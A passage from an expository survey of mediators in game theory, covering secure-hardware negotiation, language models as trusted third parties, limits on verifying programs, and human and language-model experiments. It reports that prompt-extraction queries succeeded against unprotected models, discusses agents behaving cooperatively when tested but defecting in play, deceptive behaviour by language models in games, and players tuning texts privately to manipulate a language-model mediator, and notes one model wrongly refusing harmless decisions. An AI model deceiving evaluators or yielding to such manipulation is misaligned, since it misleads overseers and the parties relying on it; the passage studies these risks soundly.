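The remaining assumption is that the mediator has no stake in the result. Even if the mediator is a fixed table, the people who write it may have a stake, and attestation would confirm a table that favours one player just as it would a fair one. Schlegel and Sun cite a 2020 result by Akbarpour and Li that many standard auction designs become infeasible if the auctioneer can exploit what bidders reveal. AI companies may have a similar conflict of interest. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) models providers whose systems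 advise large populations of clients, and treats these providers as strategic players instead of neutral mediators.

### Negotiating inside secure hardware

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose that both sides send AI agents to negotiate inside secure hardware. If the agents agree, the hardware releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor, and if they don't, it deletes everything.

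In Stephenson and colleagues' model, an invention is worth ω with the buyer's investment, and the inventor could earn a fraction α of that without the buyer. The agents split the gain from trade equally, so the price is αω + (1 − α)ω/2. For example, if the invention is worth 0.8 and the inventor could earn 0.4 without the buyer, the price is 0.6 and each side gains 0.2. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure followed by a sale is the only equilibrium outcome if the hardware is secure enough and the agents serve their owners perfectly.

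The hardware is secure enough if breaking it doesn't pay. To protect a valuable secret, the players can split it among machines from different providers so that k providers must collude to recover it. Each colluder would gain ω/k if nobody detected the breach and otherwise pay a penalty C. If each provider's breach has an independent chance p of detection, collusion doesn't pay as long as

ω ≤ k × C × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k.

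With p = 1/2, this protects secrets worth up to C when k is 1 and up to 21C when k is 3. The formula is less reassuring if one flaw affects every provider's machines, because detections would then no longer be independent.

The arrangement also tolerates some mistakes by the agents. The buyer's agent might offer too much or too little, but the seller's agent rejects low offers and a spending limit blocks very high ones. In an example where the inventor receives 60% of the value, the buyer still expects a profit with errors of up to 0.6, or up to 0.4 without the spending limit.

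Stephenson and colleagues modelled this system but did not build it. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether language models would make use of such security. Ten models each acted as the seller's agent for ten inventions. The researchers varied what they told the agent about its surroundings, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how much of the invention the agent revealed. The experiment used no secure hardware, and the researchers made up the attestation results.

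| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in secure hardware | 0.45 |
| It is in secure hardware, and attestation succeeded | 0.47 |
| It is in secure hardware, but attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when attestation failed. When it succeeded, seven revealed more than they did on an unsupported claim of security, but three revealed less, and two of those cut their disclosure by about 71%. On average, the unsupported claim had a much larger effect on disclosure than the evidence for it. This is a problem for NDAI agreements, which create value only if agents disclose when it is safe. In an earlier trial by Bottazzi and Park with the board game Diplomacy, language models that could negotiate under such an agreement formed fewer and weaker alliances. The published tests date from March 2026, and newer models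 may weigh the evidence better.

Deletion is also useful in other negotiations. Schlegel and Sun analyse games in which a player can visibly commit to forgetting something. A seller can then let a buyer inspect information before paying, because a buyer who declines will not remember it. People can't commit to forgetting, but they can send a copy of an AI agent and have the hardware erase that copy.

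### A mediator that returns one bit

Shumailov and colleagues propose using a language model as a trusted third party for questions too loosely defined for cryptography. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and the allowed inputs and outputs. For example, a regulator could ask whether a company stores customer data unsafely, and learn only "yes" or "no". The model must keep no memory of what it reads.

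The paper is mostly argument. Its one experiment tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model far less capable than current ones, could identify valid colourings of small graphs. When the model accepted a colouring, it was right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the valid ones.

Duddu and He's prototype implements much of this proposal. In one application, a model answers questions about a private document without revealing its sensitive parts. Without further protection, queries designed to extract them succeeded 57% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Retraining the model and filtering its answers cut the success rate to about 1%, while its scores on general tests fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Producing an answer takes two or three seconds, but checking it with the filter takes 8.6 seconds, and rewriting one takes another 29.4.

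Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma submit their agents' code to a mediator like this, which returns one bit, either "both will cooperate" or "not". A player whose agent will cooperate learns from the bit what the other agent will do, but a player whose agent will defect always gets "not" and learns nothing.

Repeated queries reveal more, because the other agent may respond to details of the program it faces. Suppose the agent cooperates only with programs that pay it a secret minimum, a whole-dollar amount from $1 to $1,024. A player can submit a program that cooperates and pays $512. A positive answer means the minimum is $512 or less. Each further query can halve the remaining range, so ten answers reveal the exact amount. In general, n answers can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities.

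Even one bit of information can be valuable. Stephenson and colleagues point out that merely learning that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have helped rival atomic bomb programmes avoid dead ends.

The obvious remedy is to limit the number of queries, but a model without memory can't count them. A separate ledger could keep count, though the limit would work only if players couldn't evade it with new accounts. Schlegel and Sun also describe one-time programs, which run exactly once and then delete their secrets, but in practice these too depend on secure hardware.

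A more basic problem is that the players may still be free to act after they hear the verdict. If the mediator announces that both will cooperate, each can gain by defecting instead. The verdict is then no more binding than a recommendation, so both defect.

The mediator's verdict must therefore apply to the program that will make the move. Secure hardware can ensure this by running the same code that the mediator inspected. The program must also not accept new instructions after the inspection. If it cooperates "unless my owner sends a message by noon", the mediator would have to predict whether the owner will send that message.

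### What a mediator can learn from code

Even when both programs are fixed, the mediator may be unable to predict what they will do. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can correctly decide any non-trivial property of behaviour for every program. For example, an agent might run an arbitrary calculation and cooperate only if the calculation finishes. To predict whether the agent will ever cooperate, the mediator would have to determine whether the calculation finishes, which no algorithm can do for every calculation. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that interact with their surroundings.

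A deadline makes a single game decidable, because the mediator can run both programs with the inputs they will receive and treat any that haven't finished in time as defecting. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that this can't be made much faster in general, because any checker that is always right has to run for essentially the whole time limit on some programs.

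Promises about an unlimited future are harder to verify. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, is true. Watching the program can reveal a violation but can never rule out a later one. A mediator certifying that an agent will never defect would face the same difficulty.

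Because the mediator's rule is public, an agent can also run a copy of the mediator on itself and do the opposite of what the copy predicts. Suppose the other agent always cooperates. If the mediator predicts that both will cooperate, the first agent defects, and if it predicts that they won't, the first agent cooperates, so the mediator is wrong either way. The mediator can avoid this by giving the agents less computing time than it needs, so that they can't finish running the copy.

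The reverse problem arises if both agents cooperate exactly when the verdict is positive. Either verdict is then correct, so the mediator determines the outcome instead of predicting it.

Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that hard cases are atypical and come mainly from adversaries. This offers little reassurance for games, because a player may profit from writing a hard case.

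Many AI agents are neural networks, which raise a different difficulty. A network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers always finishes, so a mediator can easily test what the agent does with the exact prompt it will receive. But the mediator generally can't work out from the weights what the agent would do with every possible prompt. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

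A test also fails if the agent can recognise it, because the agent might cooperate when the mediator runs it and defect in the actual game. This could easily happen, since Bottazzi and Park found that a sentence or two about the models' surroundings substantially changed their behaviour. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* notes that language models playing games with visible source code have shown both cooperative and deceptive behaviour.

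One reply is to accept only agents whose form makes them easy to check. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs do, doesn't cover properties of their descriptions, such as having at most 100 states. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) traces the difficulty to allowing arbitrary programs and then trying to govern their behaviour. In a game with two actions per player, Gudmundsson and Hougaard's players have only four possible reaction functions each, so a mediator can check every combination.

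Such restrictions exclude some acceptable agents. Pérez-Acle proves that if a list of approved programs can be described in n bits and contains no unsafe program, it must omit some safe program of about n bits. But a gatekeeper can avoid having to judge every program if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse.

Delegating the action is simpler still, because a mediator that plays for its clients doesn't have to predict them. The three-entry table for the prisoner's dilemma works without reading any code. If the agents are complicated, the mediator can run each one once inside secure hardware and use its output as the actual move, so there is no separate test for an agent to recognise. Predictions are needed mainly when players can't hand over the action, for example because it happens outside any machine or unfolds over months. In those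 cases it is also hardest to ensure that the inspected program is the one that acts.

### A language model as mediator

Tewolde and colleagues have language models design mediators that are short tables. With two players, the table has two entries, one for the action the mediator plays when one player delegates and one for the action it plays when both do. Anyone can check the table by hand. If a language model is itself the mediator, its rule consists of a prompt and billions of weights, and players can predict its actions only from experience or by running it.

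*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tests a mediator of this kind. One player, the dictator, can share a sum equally with another or take it all. Each player writes a strategy in ordinary language, and a language model reads both texts and decides what the dictator does. Glass entered nine strategies, which gives 81 pairings. A second model agreed with the first model's decisions in 79 of them, and a third agreed in 78.

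All the disagreements involved borderline judgements, such as whether a strategy that shares with exploiters deserves punishment. For those pairings, replacing the model would change the rule even if every published text stayed the same. One model also declined eight decisions because its security filter misclassified a harmless strategy as a cyberattack, so another model made them instead.

Some strategy texts don't determine the decision. If both strategies are "share if and only if the other would share with me", then mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with them. The model chose sharing. Glass attributes this to the model's disposition, since neither strategy requires it.

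Players have a strong incentive to influence how the model classifies them. With the amounts Glass used, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as they lose by giving one, so a player mistaken for an exploiter misses out on a lot. A player might write a text that sounds cooperative but isn't, or one designed to manipulate the model. Duddu and He's experiments show that unprotected models can be manipulated, at least into revealing secrets.

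The first assumption, that the rule is public, makes manipulation easier. Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers can use an open model to develop misleading inputs in private. One party could try thousands of texts on its own copy of the mediator and submit the most persuasive one. Players can't manipulate a short table this way, because its only input is who has delegated.

When a language model is the mediator, the setting becomes a program game again. Glass traces his design to Tennenholtz's program equilibrium. The players' texts serve as programs that respond to each other, and the model runs them. Paraphrasing a text no longer destroys cooperation, as it did when programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, but the model may misinterpret the text.

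Players can also make their choices depend on the mediator's code. An agent might delegate only to a mediator with a particular fingerprint, so two players who insist on different versions of the same model would both decline to delegate. If the agents and the mediator simulate each other, the simulations may never end unless they use the random stopping rules that Oesterheld and others developed for programs. The folk theorems for programs also assume that everyone knows how a program will behave against a given opposing program. When a language model is the interpreter, players can rely on a threat or a promise only if they can predict how the model will read it.

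## Laboratory experiments with people

When a mediator's advice is a correlated equilibrium, it is stable for everyone to obey it. It is also stable for everyone to ignore it and play a Nash equilibrium of the original game, since nobody gains by being the only one to listen. Only experiments can show which outcome people will reach. In a typical experiment, students play a small game for money on networked computers. The experimenter announces a distribution, and the software draws a recommendation for each player from it.

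### Good and bad advice

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had 192 people, mostly students, play this version of chicken.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **Defect** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the game has two Nash equilibria in which one player defects and the other cooperates. In the mixed equilibrium, each player defects with probability 2/5 and has an expected payoff of 5.4.

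Duffy and Feltovich tested four kinds of advice. Each person saw only one kind and played 40 rounds against changing opponents, 20 with advice and 20 without. Three kinds were correlated equilibria: a coin toss between the two unequal Nash equilibria, a "good" one that pays more than the coin toss, and a "bad" one that pays less than the mixed equilibrium. The fourth, "very good" advice, would have paid the most if everyone had followed it, but it wasn't an equilibrium. The table shows how often people followed each kind, and how often their actions would have matched the advice by chance if they had ignored it and played the mixed equilibrium.

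| Advice | Both cooperate | Only one defects | Both defect | Payoff if all obey | Followed | Match by chance | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Good | 33% | 67% | 0% | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Bad | 0% | 80% | 20% | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 80% | 20% | 0% | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

People followed the advice much more often than chance only when it was a correlated equilibrium that paid more than the mixed equilibrium. If they had simply been trying to please the experimenter, they would have followed the "very good" advice too. The instructions also said that the advice was optional, and a quiz checked that people understood this.

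Under the very good advice, a player told to cooperate knows there is an eight-in-nine chance that the other player was told the same. Defecting then yields 8 on average, while obeying yields 6.56. People followed about 75% of these recommendations to cooperate at first, but only a little over half by the last rounds.

The bad advice failed even though obeying it is an equilibrium. A player told to cooperate knows that the other has been told to defect, so obeying should pay 3 and disobeying 0. But people told to defect did so only 48% of the time. Against such opponents, cooperating pays about 5.1 and defecting about 4.7, so the advantage of obeying falls from 3 to about 0.4. Duffy and Feltovich also mention a referee's alternative explanation, that the bad and very good advice require harder arithmetic. With the other two kinds of advice, the chance that the other player has been told to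 cooperate is always 0, 1/2 or 1.

Even the good advice hardly raised earnings, from 5.39 per round without any advice to 5.44 with it. People would have earned 6.33 if everyone had followed it. Both players followed the advice in only 53% of pairs, and 14% of pairs ended in mutual defection, which the advice never recommends. The differences in average payoff between the four kinds of advice were not statistically significant.

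The stakes were small. Duffy and Feltovich paid $1 per point for one randomly chosen round out of each 20. A player told to cooperate under the good advice gains half a point by obeying if the other player obeys too, which is worth 2.5 cents on average. Some of the disobedience may therefore be carelessness that larger stakes would reduce.

Students who have just passed a quiz on the rules may follow advice more reliably than other people would. In an online matching experiment, Fiala and co-authors found that people followed recommendations too rarely even when individual and group interests agreed. They did so even less often when those interests clashed, and those who still followed the recommendations had largely misunderstood the policy.

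### Doubt about the other player

People might disobey recommendations because they distrust or misunderstand them, or because they doubt that the other player will obey. Cason and Sharma separated these explanations in a 2007 experiment that Duffy and Feltovich summarise. In Cason and Sharma's version of chicken, each player got 39 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 48 and the other got 9. Both players were advised to cooperate a quarter of the time, and otherwise one was advised to defect and the other to cooperate. People followed about 80% of the recommendations.

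A player told to cooperate in this game knows there is a 0.6 probability that the other player has been told to defect. If the other player obeys, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 39 = 21 from cooperating and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 48 = 21 from defecting. Defecting therefore becomes the better choice if the player even slightly suspects that an opponent told to defect will cooperate instead.

Cason and Sharma then replaced the human opponents with computer programs that always followed the advice. People followed the same advice more often against these programs. They did so even when another person received the program's earnings, so the increase didn't depend on removing concern for another person's payoff. Cason and Sharma concluded that people had failed to follow the advice mainly because they doubted that the other player would follow it. Duffy and Feltovich think that concern for the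 other player's payoff and mistakes also had some effect.

*Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether privacy makes advice harder to follow. The 96 participants played a game of chicken in which mutual cooperation pays 14 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 17 while the other player gets 11. Half the participants received advice from a coin toss between the two unequal equilibria, so each player could infer what the other had been told. The others received private advice with the same three-cell distribution as the good advice above. Both kinds of advice pay each player 14 on average if everyone follows them.

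People followed 78% of the coin-toss advice and 72% of the private advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. They followed recommendations to cooperate 88% of the time with the coin toss and 75% with private advice, which was a significant difference. A player who disobeys a recommendation to cooperate expects to lose 9 points under the coin toss but only 3 under the private advice, so the incentives may explain the gap better than privacy does.

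The instructions for the private advice explained the probabilities and told people that obeying would earn them more on average if the other player obeyed. People still disobeyed more than a quarter of the time, so misunderstanding the advice is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Advice that favours one player

Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, studied how 288 people in Istanbul responded to recommendations that gave both players the same chance of the larger payoff but could leave one with much less than the other. In each game, the players earned nothing unless they chose different actions, in which case one action paid more than the other. A computer randomly recommended the higher-paying action to one player and the lower-paying action to the other.

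For a player who cares only about money, accepting the smaller payoff n is worthwhile if the favoured player obeys with probability at least M/(M + n), where M is the larger payoff. The last column gives this threshold.

| Larger and smaller payoff | Unfavoured player obeyed | Favoured player obeyed | Obedience needed from favoured player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | 84% | 92% | 59% |
| 13 and 7 | 79% | 87% | 65% |
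| 10 and 4 | 67% | 94% | 71% |
| 7 and 1 | 58% | 91% | 88% |
| 10 and 1 | 47% | 87% | 91% |
| 13 and 1 | 41% | 92% | 93% |

Unfavoured players obeyed less often when the payoffs were more unequal or when they had less to lose by disobeying. Anbarcı and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes, which leads some people to give up a small payoff so that the other player doesn't get a large one.

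The last two rows also have a selfish explanation. Favoured players disobeyed often enough that an unfavoured player could earn slightly more on average by choosing the better action and hoping the favoured player would back down. But this can't explain all the disobedience. In a later part of the experiment, one player in each pair chose whether the pair would receive advice. When the payoffs were 10 and 1 and the pair received advice, favoured players obeyed 98% of the time, so unfavoured players could no longer gain by disobeying, but they still did so half the time.

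Players who had the choice asked for advice 78% of the time, and about as often in the most unequal games as in the others. Anbarcı and colleagues also cite a 2017 experiment by Kurz and colleagues, in which changing each player's chance of being favoured had little effect on obedience.

### Committing before the draw

In *Nash vs. Coarse Correlation*, Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020) tested whether people would commit to a random device before learning its result, as in a coarse correlated equilibrium. They used Moulin and Vial's earlier game and device, but replaced the two payoffs of 7 with 5. If both players commit, each now has an expected payoff of 3.33, compared with 3 in the Nash equilibrium (Top, Left).

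In the main version of the experiment, 48 people played 20 rounds with changing partners. Both players committed in only 31 of 480 pairings, or 6.5%. Individuals committed about 22% of the time, and less often as the rounds went on. When neither player committed, they usually played (Top, Left). When people kept the same partners throughout, both committed in 9.2% of pairings, which was not a significant increase.

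Dislike of the gamble itself doesn't explain why people rejected the device. When individuals in an experiment by Georgalos and colleagues chose between a certain £3 and an equal chance of £2, £3 or £5, they took the gamble 71% of the time. They still took it 66% of the time when it also determined another person's payoff and could give one of them £5 and the other £2.

Committing to the device was risky because the other player might decline. A player who commits alone is assigned a random action and expects only 1.67 if the other plays the Nash equilibrium, but would earn 3 by declining and playing the equilibrium too. So committing is better than declining and playing Top or Left only if the other player commits with a probability of at least 2/3, which is three times the rate in the experiment.

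An acting mediator could remove this risk by playing the Nash action for anyone who delegates alone. Against an opponent playing the Nash equilibrium, a lone delegator would then get 3, the same as without delegating. If both players delegated, each would still expect 3.33. Georgalos and colleagues didn't test this, so their result doesn't show that people would reject an acting mediator.

Researchers have hardly tested acting mediators on people. Georgalos and colleagues mention a related 2018 experiment by Reischmann and Oechssler, who found strong support for a mechanism in which people make conditional commitments to contribute to a public good.

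Other experiments let people delegate to machines, but not to a shared mediator whose actions depend on who has delegated. *Combining people and machines*, from the Brussels machine-learning group MLG ULB, describes experiments in which participants had to coordinate to prevent a loss for everyone. Delegating to autonomous agents increased cooperation.

In experiments with remotely driven vehicles, machines took over only part of each player's move. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado et al., 2023) found among 150 pairs that automatic braking made people more willing to give way. Automatic steering can have the opposite effect. In a later experiment using the game of chicken, *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism* (Shirado et al., 2025) found that realistic surroundings encouraged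 people to reciprocate, but that people with steering assistance became self-centred instead.

### Coordinating without the experimenter's advice

People can sometimes correlate their choices themselves. Duffy and Feltovich describe a 1998 experiment by Moreno and Wooders in which three players each choose heads or tails. Two of them win if all three choices match, and the third wins otherwise. If the two allies toss separate coins, they win a quarter of the time, but if they secretly agree on a random side, they win half the time. Moreno and Wooders let players exchange private messages before choosing, and the allies' choices became highly correlated. Players need to secretly randomize together in this way to punish a third player as harshly as a mediator can.

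Duffy and Feltovich found no such correlation in the rounds without advice, where people couldn't talk and their opponents kept changing. But Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) found that players respond to regret, as in Hart and Mas-Colell's learning rule, and say that people may learn to correlate their actions without a device.

Designing good advice is harder than following it, at least in some games. In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose the probabilities of recommendations for computerized players, who followed them only if doing so was in their interest. Participants earned money only if the players followed every recommendation, and they earned more when the worse-off player's expected payoff was higher. Participants had five attempts at each game.

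In the battle of the sexes, 79% of designers found the best correlated equilibrium. In two versions of chicken, over 90% found some correlated equilibrium, but only 18% and 30% found the best one. In the prisoner's dilemma, only 37% found the only advice both players would follow, which is to defect. Many kept recommending cooperation anyway. People choosing a mediator for themselves might make the same mistake and pick one that promises outcomes it can't achieve.

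### Trust in the source of advice

In most of these experiments, people had good reason to trust the mediator. The experimenter announced the probabilities and had no stake in the result, and a computer made the draws. Duffy and Feltovich chose this setting to give correlated equilibrium its best chance of success. People may be less willing to obey a mediator they know less about, even if its advice is just as good.

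An AI adviser might be such a mediator. *Chatbot or Humanaut* (2024) compares the effects of advice from people and from generative AI in one-off social dilemmas. Players preferred human advice and were willing to pay more for it. After receiving it, they also cooperated more in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too, and gave more in public goods and dictator games. We can't infer from this how people would respond to an AI that draws private recommendations from a correlated equilibrium, because the content of the advice mattered as well as its source.

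AI advice could also affect players who don't receive it, if they wonder how it will influence the others. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) studied people who could not use AI but knew that other members of their group might. They varied whether the others had access to AI in a public goods game and in a weakest-link game, where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. They found that AI can affect strategic interactions in this way.

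## Experiments with learning agents and language models

Researchers have tested acting mediators mainly on programs. Earlier experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more. Recent experiments use language models, which can read the rules of a game, propose a mediator and decide whether to delegate to it.

### Training a mediator with its clients

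In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev trained a mediator alongside the agents it could act for. The mediator is a neural network that learns what to play for each group of delegators, and each agent learns separately whether to delegate.

A mediator that learns only to maximise its clients' total payoff can give agents a reason not to use it. Suppose three agents can each contribute one unit to a fund, which doubles the contributions and splits them equally among all three. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If only two delegate to the mediator, it maximises their total payoff by contributing for both, and each gains 1/3. But the agent that stayed out then gains 4/3, more than the 1 it would gain by joining.

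Ivanov and colleagues therefore add two constraints. An agent who delegates must expect at least as much reward as it would get by leaving the group, and an agent who stays out must not expect more than it would get by joining. During training, each constraint has a weight that rises as long as agents gain by breaking it. The weights make the mediator put more value on the rewards of clients who are tempted to leave, and count outsiders' gains against its own reward.

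With three agents, the best solution is for the mediator to contribute on behalf of a group of two only 75% of the time. This cuts the outsider's gain from 4/3 to 1, so an agent no longer does better by staying out. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time. With ten agents, the unconstrained mediator scored only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, and agents delegated only 16% of the time. With the constraints, the score rose to 0.827 and agents delegated 96% of the time.

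The constraints can also bring a mediator close to the best total payoff that the players' security levels allow. In an asymmetric prisoner's dilemma, the outcome with the highest total payoff, 5, gives the second player nothing, but that player can guarantee 1 by defecting. An unconstrained mediator chose the highest-total outcome, and the second player refused to delegate. The best mediated equilibrium mixes that outcome equally with mutual cooperation, for a total of 4.5. The constrained mediator reached about 4.35.

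The agents learned by repeatedly playing small games with known solutions. A language model can face an unfamiliar mediator and have to decide from a description whether to let it move on the model's behalf.

### Six language models and four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to compare ways of getting self-interested language models to cooperate. It uses four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but rational players defect.

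One game is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the first table. In the public goods game, each of three players can keep one unit or contribute it. Contributions grow by half and the players split them equally, so a contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.5 from their own contribution.

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2. Naming 4 against 5 therefore earns 6 instead of the 5 from matching, and the same reasoning leads both players down to 2.

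In the trust game, player 1 has already invested $1 with player 2 and decides whether to add another $4. Player 2 quadruples the investment and decides, without seeing player 1's choice, whether to share the proceeds equally. If player 1 adds the $4 and player 2 shares, each gets $10. But player 2 earns more by not sharing, so player 1 doesn't add the $4, and each gets $4.

The six models, all since superseded, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points and labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, so that names such as "defect" would not reveal what kind of game it was.

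For mediation, each model first proposed a table with one action for every possible number of delegators. The models then saw all the proposals and voted for every one they approved of. The proposal with the most votes became the mediator, and each model chose whether to delegate to it or choose its own action.

Contracts went through the same stages of proposal and voting. A contract attaches a payment to each action and takes effect only if every player signs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract might make any defector pay the other player 2. Whatever the other player does, defecting then earns 1 and cooperating earns 2, so cooperation becomes the dominant action.

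Tewolde and colleagues also tested repeated play with the same partner, and reputation, where partners change but each player sees what the others did before. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

In theory, mediation, contracts and repetition should all work equally well, and so should reputation if players can see far enough back. Tewolde and colleagues' theorem about cells that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium applies to all four mechanisms. When the game repeats, the theorem requires a high enough chance that it continues. For mediation, the theorem also covers how players propose and vote on mediators. In the equilibrium, everyone proposes the same mediator, approves only that one and returns to the Nash equilibrium if a different one wins.

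The table shows the models' scores, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, long histories** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
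| **Reputation, short histories** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Long histories also include what a partner's earlier partners had done. The theorem for reputation requires this extra information, but the models did worse with it.

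Contracts scored higher than mediation mainly because of the public goods game. Across the other three games, mediation averaged 0.77 and contracts averaged 0.78. The overall averages also overlap within the margins of error that Tewolde and colleagues report, which are 0.08 for mediation and 0.04 for contracts.

### Why mediation fell short of full cooperation

Much of the shortfall came from GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which averaged 0.24 and 0.58 with mediation, while the other four models averaged between 0.76 and 0.87. The two weaker models often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant choice but still randomized to "stay unpredictable".

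One such player lowers everyone's score, because if it defects instead of delegating, both players get the payoff of mutual defection. The damage is greater in larger groups, which are more likely to include such a player. If the six models are equally common, a random pair has a 56% chance of including at least one of the two weaker models, and a random group of three has a 70% chance. This may partly explain why mediation did worst in the public goods game, the only one with three players.

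In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. In the public goods game, for example, a mediator fails if it contributes when only two of the three players delegate, because the third player gets 2 by keeping their unit and only 1.5 by joining. Ivanov and colleagues' second constraint addresses this free-riding problem.

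The vote filtered out many bad proposals. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time, and one good mediator was often enough.

Contracts may be easier than mediators for a weak model to use, because once everyone has signed a well-designed contract, cooperation is the best action whatever the others do. A mediator can make delegating weakly dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, but Tewolde and colleagues note that no mediator can do so in the traveller's dilemma or the trust game. In those games, a model should delegate only if it expects the other player to delegate too.

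The last column of the table comes from a simulation of what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. The six models start equally common. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more than average become more common and the others become rarer. With mediation, the models that fail to delegate die out, and the score rises to 1.00. Without any mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated unprompted, disappears because the others exploit it, and the score falls from 0.07 to 0.02.

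The simulation reuses payoffs from the original matches, so no model learns anything new. It also assumes that users can tell which model earns more and are free to switch. Still, it suggests that the low average for mediation reflects the mix of players more than a flaw in the mechanism. Models that cooperate under mediation earn more than those that don't, so competition favours them.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested the models on the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and gives each player a payoff of 5. The models averaged 3.67 without any mechanism, 4.71 with mediation and 4.33 with contracts. A mediator can thus help models choose the better of two equilibria, as well as reach outcomes that are not equilibria of the original game. But reputation with short histories did even better, averaging 4.96, so players may not need a mediator to act for them when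 their only problem is coordination.

### A marketplace with saboteurs

CoopEval uses small games with clearly stated payoffs. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen tested mediation in a market of 18 agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3, over 200 rounds. Each agent can produce one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 for every unit it consumes of the other two. Agents therefore have to barter, and an agent can cheat by accepting goods without delivering its own.

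Each agent's only goal is its own utility. Agents can send messages in every condition and remember how past partners behaved, but they can trade only with seven to nine neighbours.

The mediator that the agents choose at the start can carry out a trade as offered, split the difference between two offers or cancel the trade. Neither side can cheat if both delegate to the mediator.

Ng and Shen compared mediation with seven other conditions. They added four programs that always cheat at round 51, four more at round 101 and eight more at round 151. By the end, 16 of the 34 participants were these programs. The table gives the average utility of the original agents, summed over the rounds.

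| Condition | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Agents can drop partners and seek new ones | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Automatic fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints to a court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
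| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation produced 29% more utility than communication alone. Agents delegated 57.8% of trades to the mediator, and none of the remaining trades ended in cheating. Ng and Shen suggest that the option of using a mediator deterred cheating even in trades that didn't use one. Agents may instead have delegated the risky trades and dealt directly with partners they already trusted.

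Utility under mediation rose in every 50-round period, even as more cheats arrived. Ng and Shen interpret this as recovery under pressure. But the agents were also gaining experience of one another, and no run lasted 200 rounds without cheats, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from experience.

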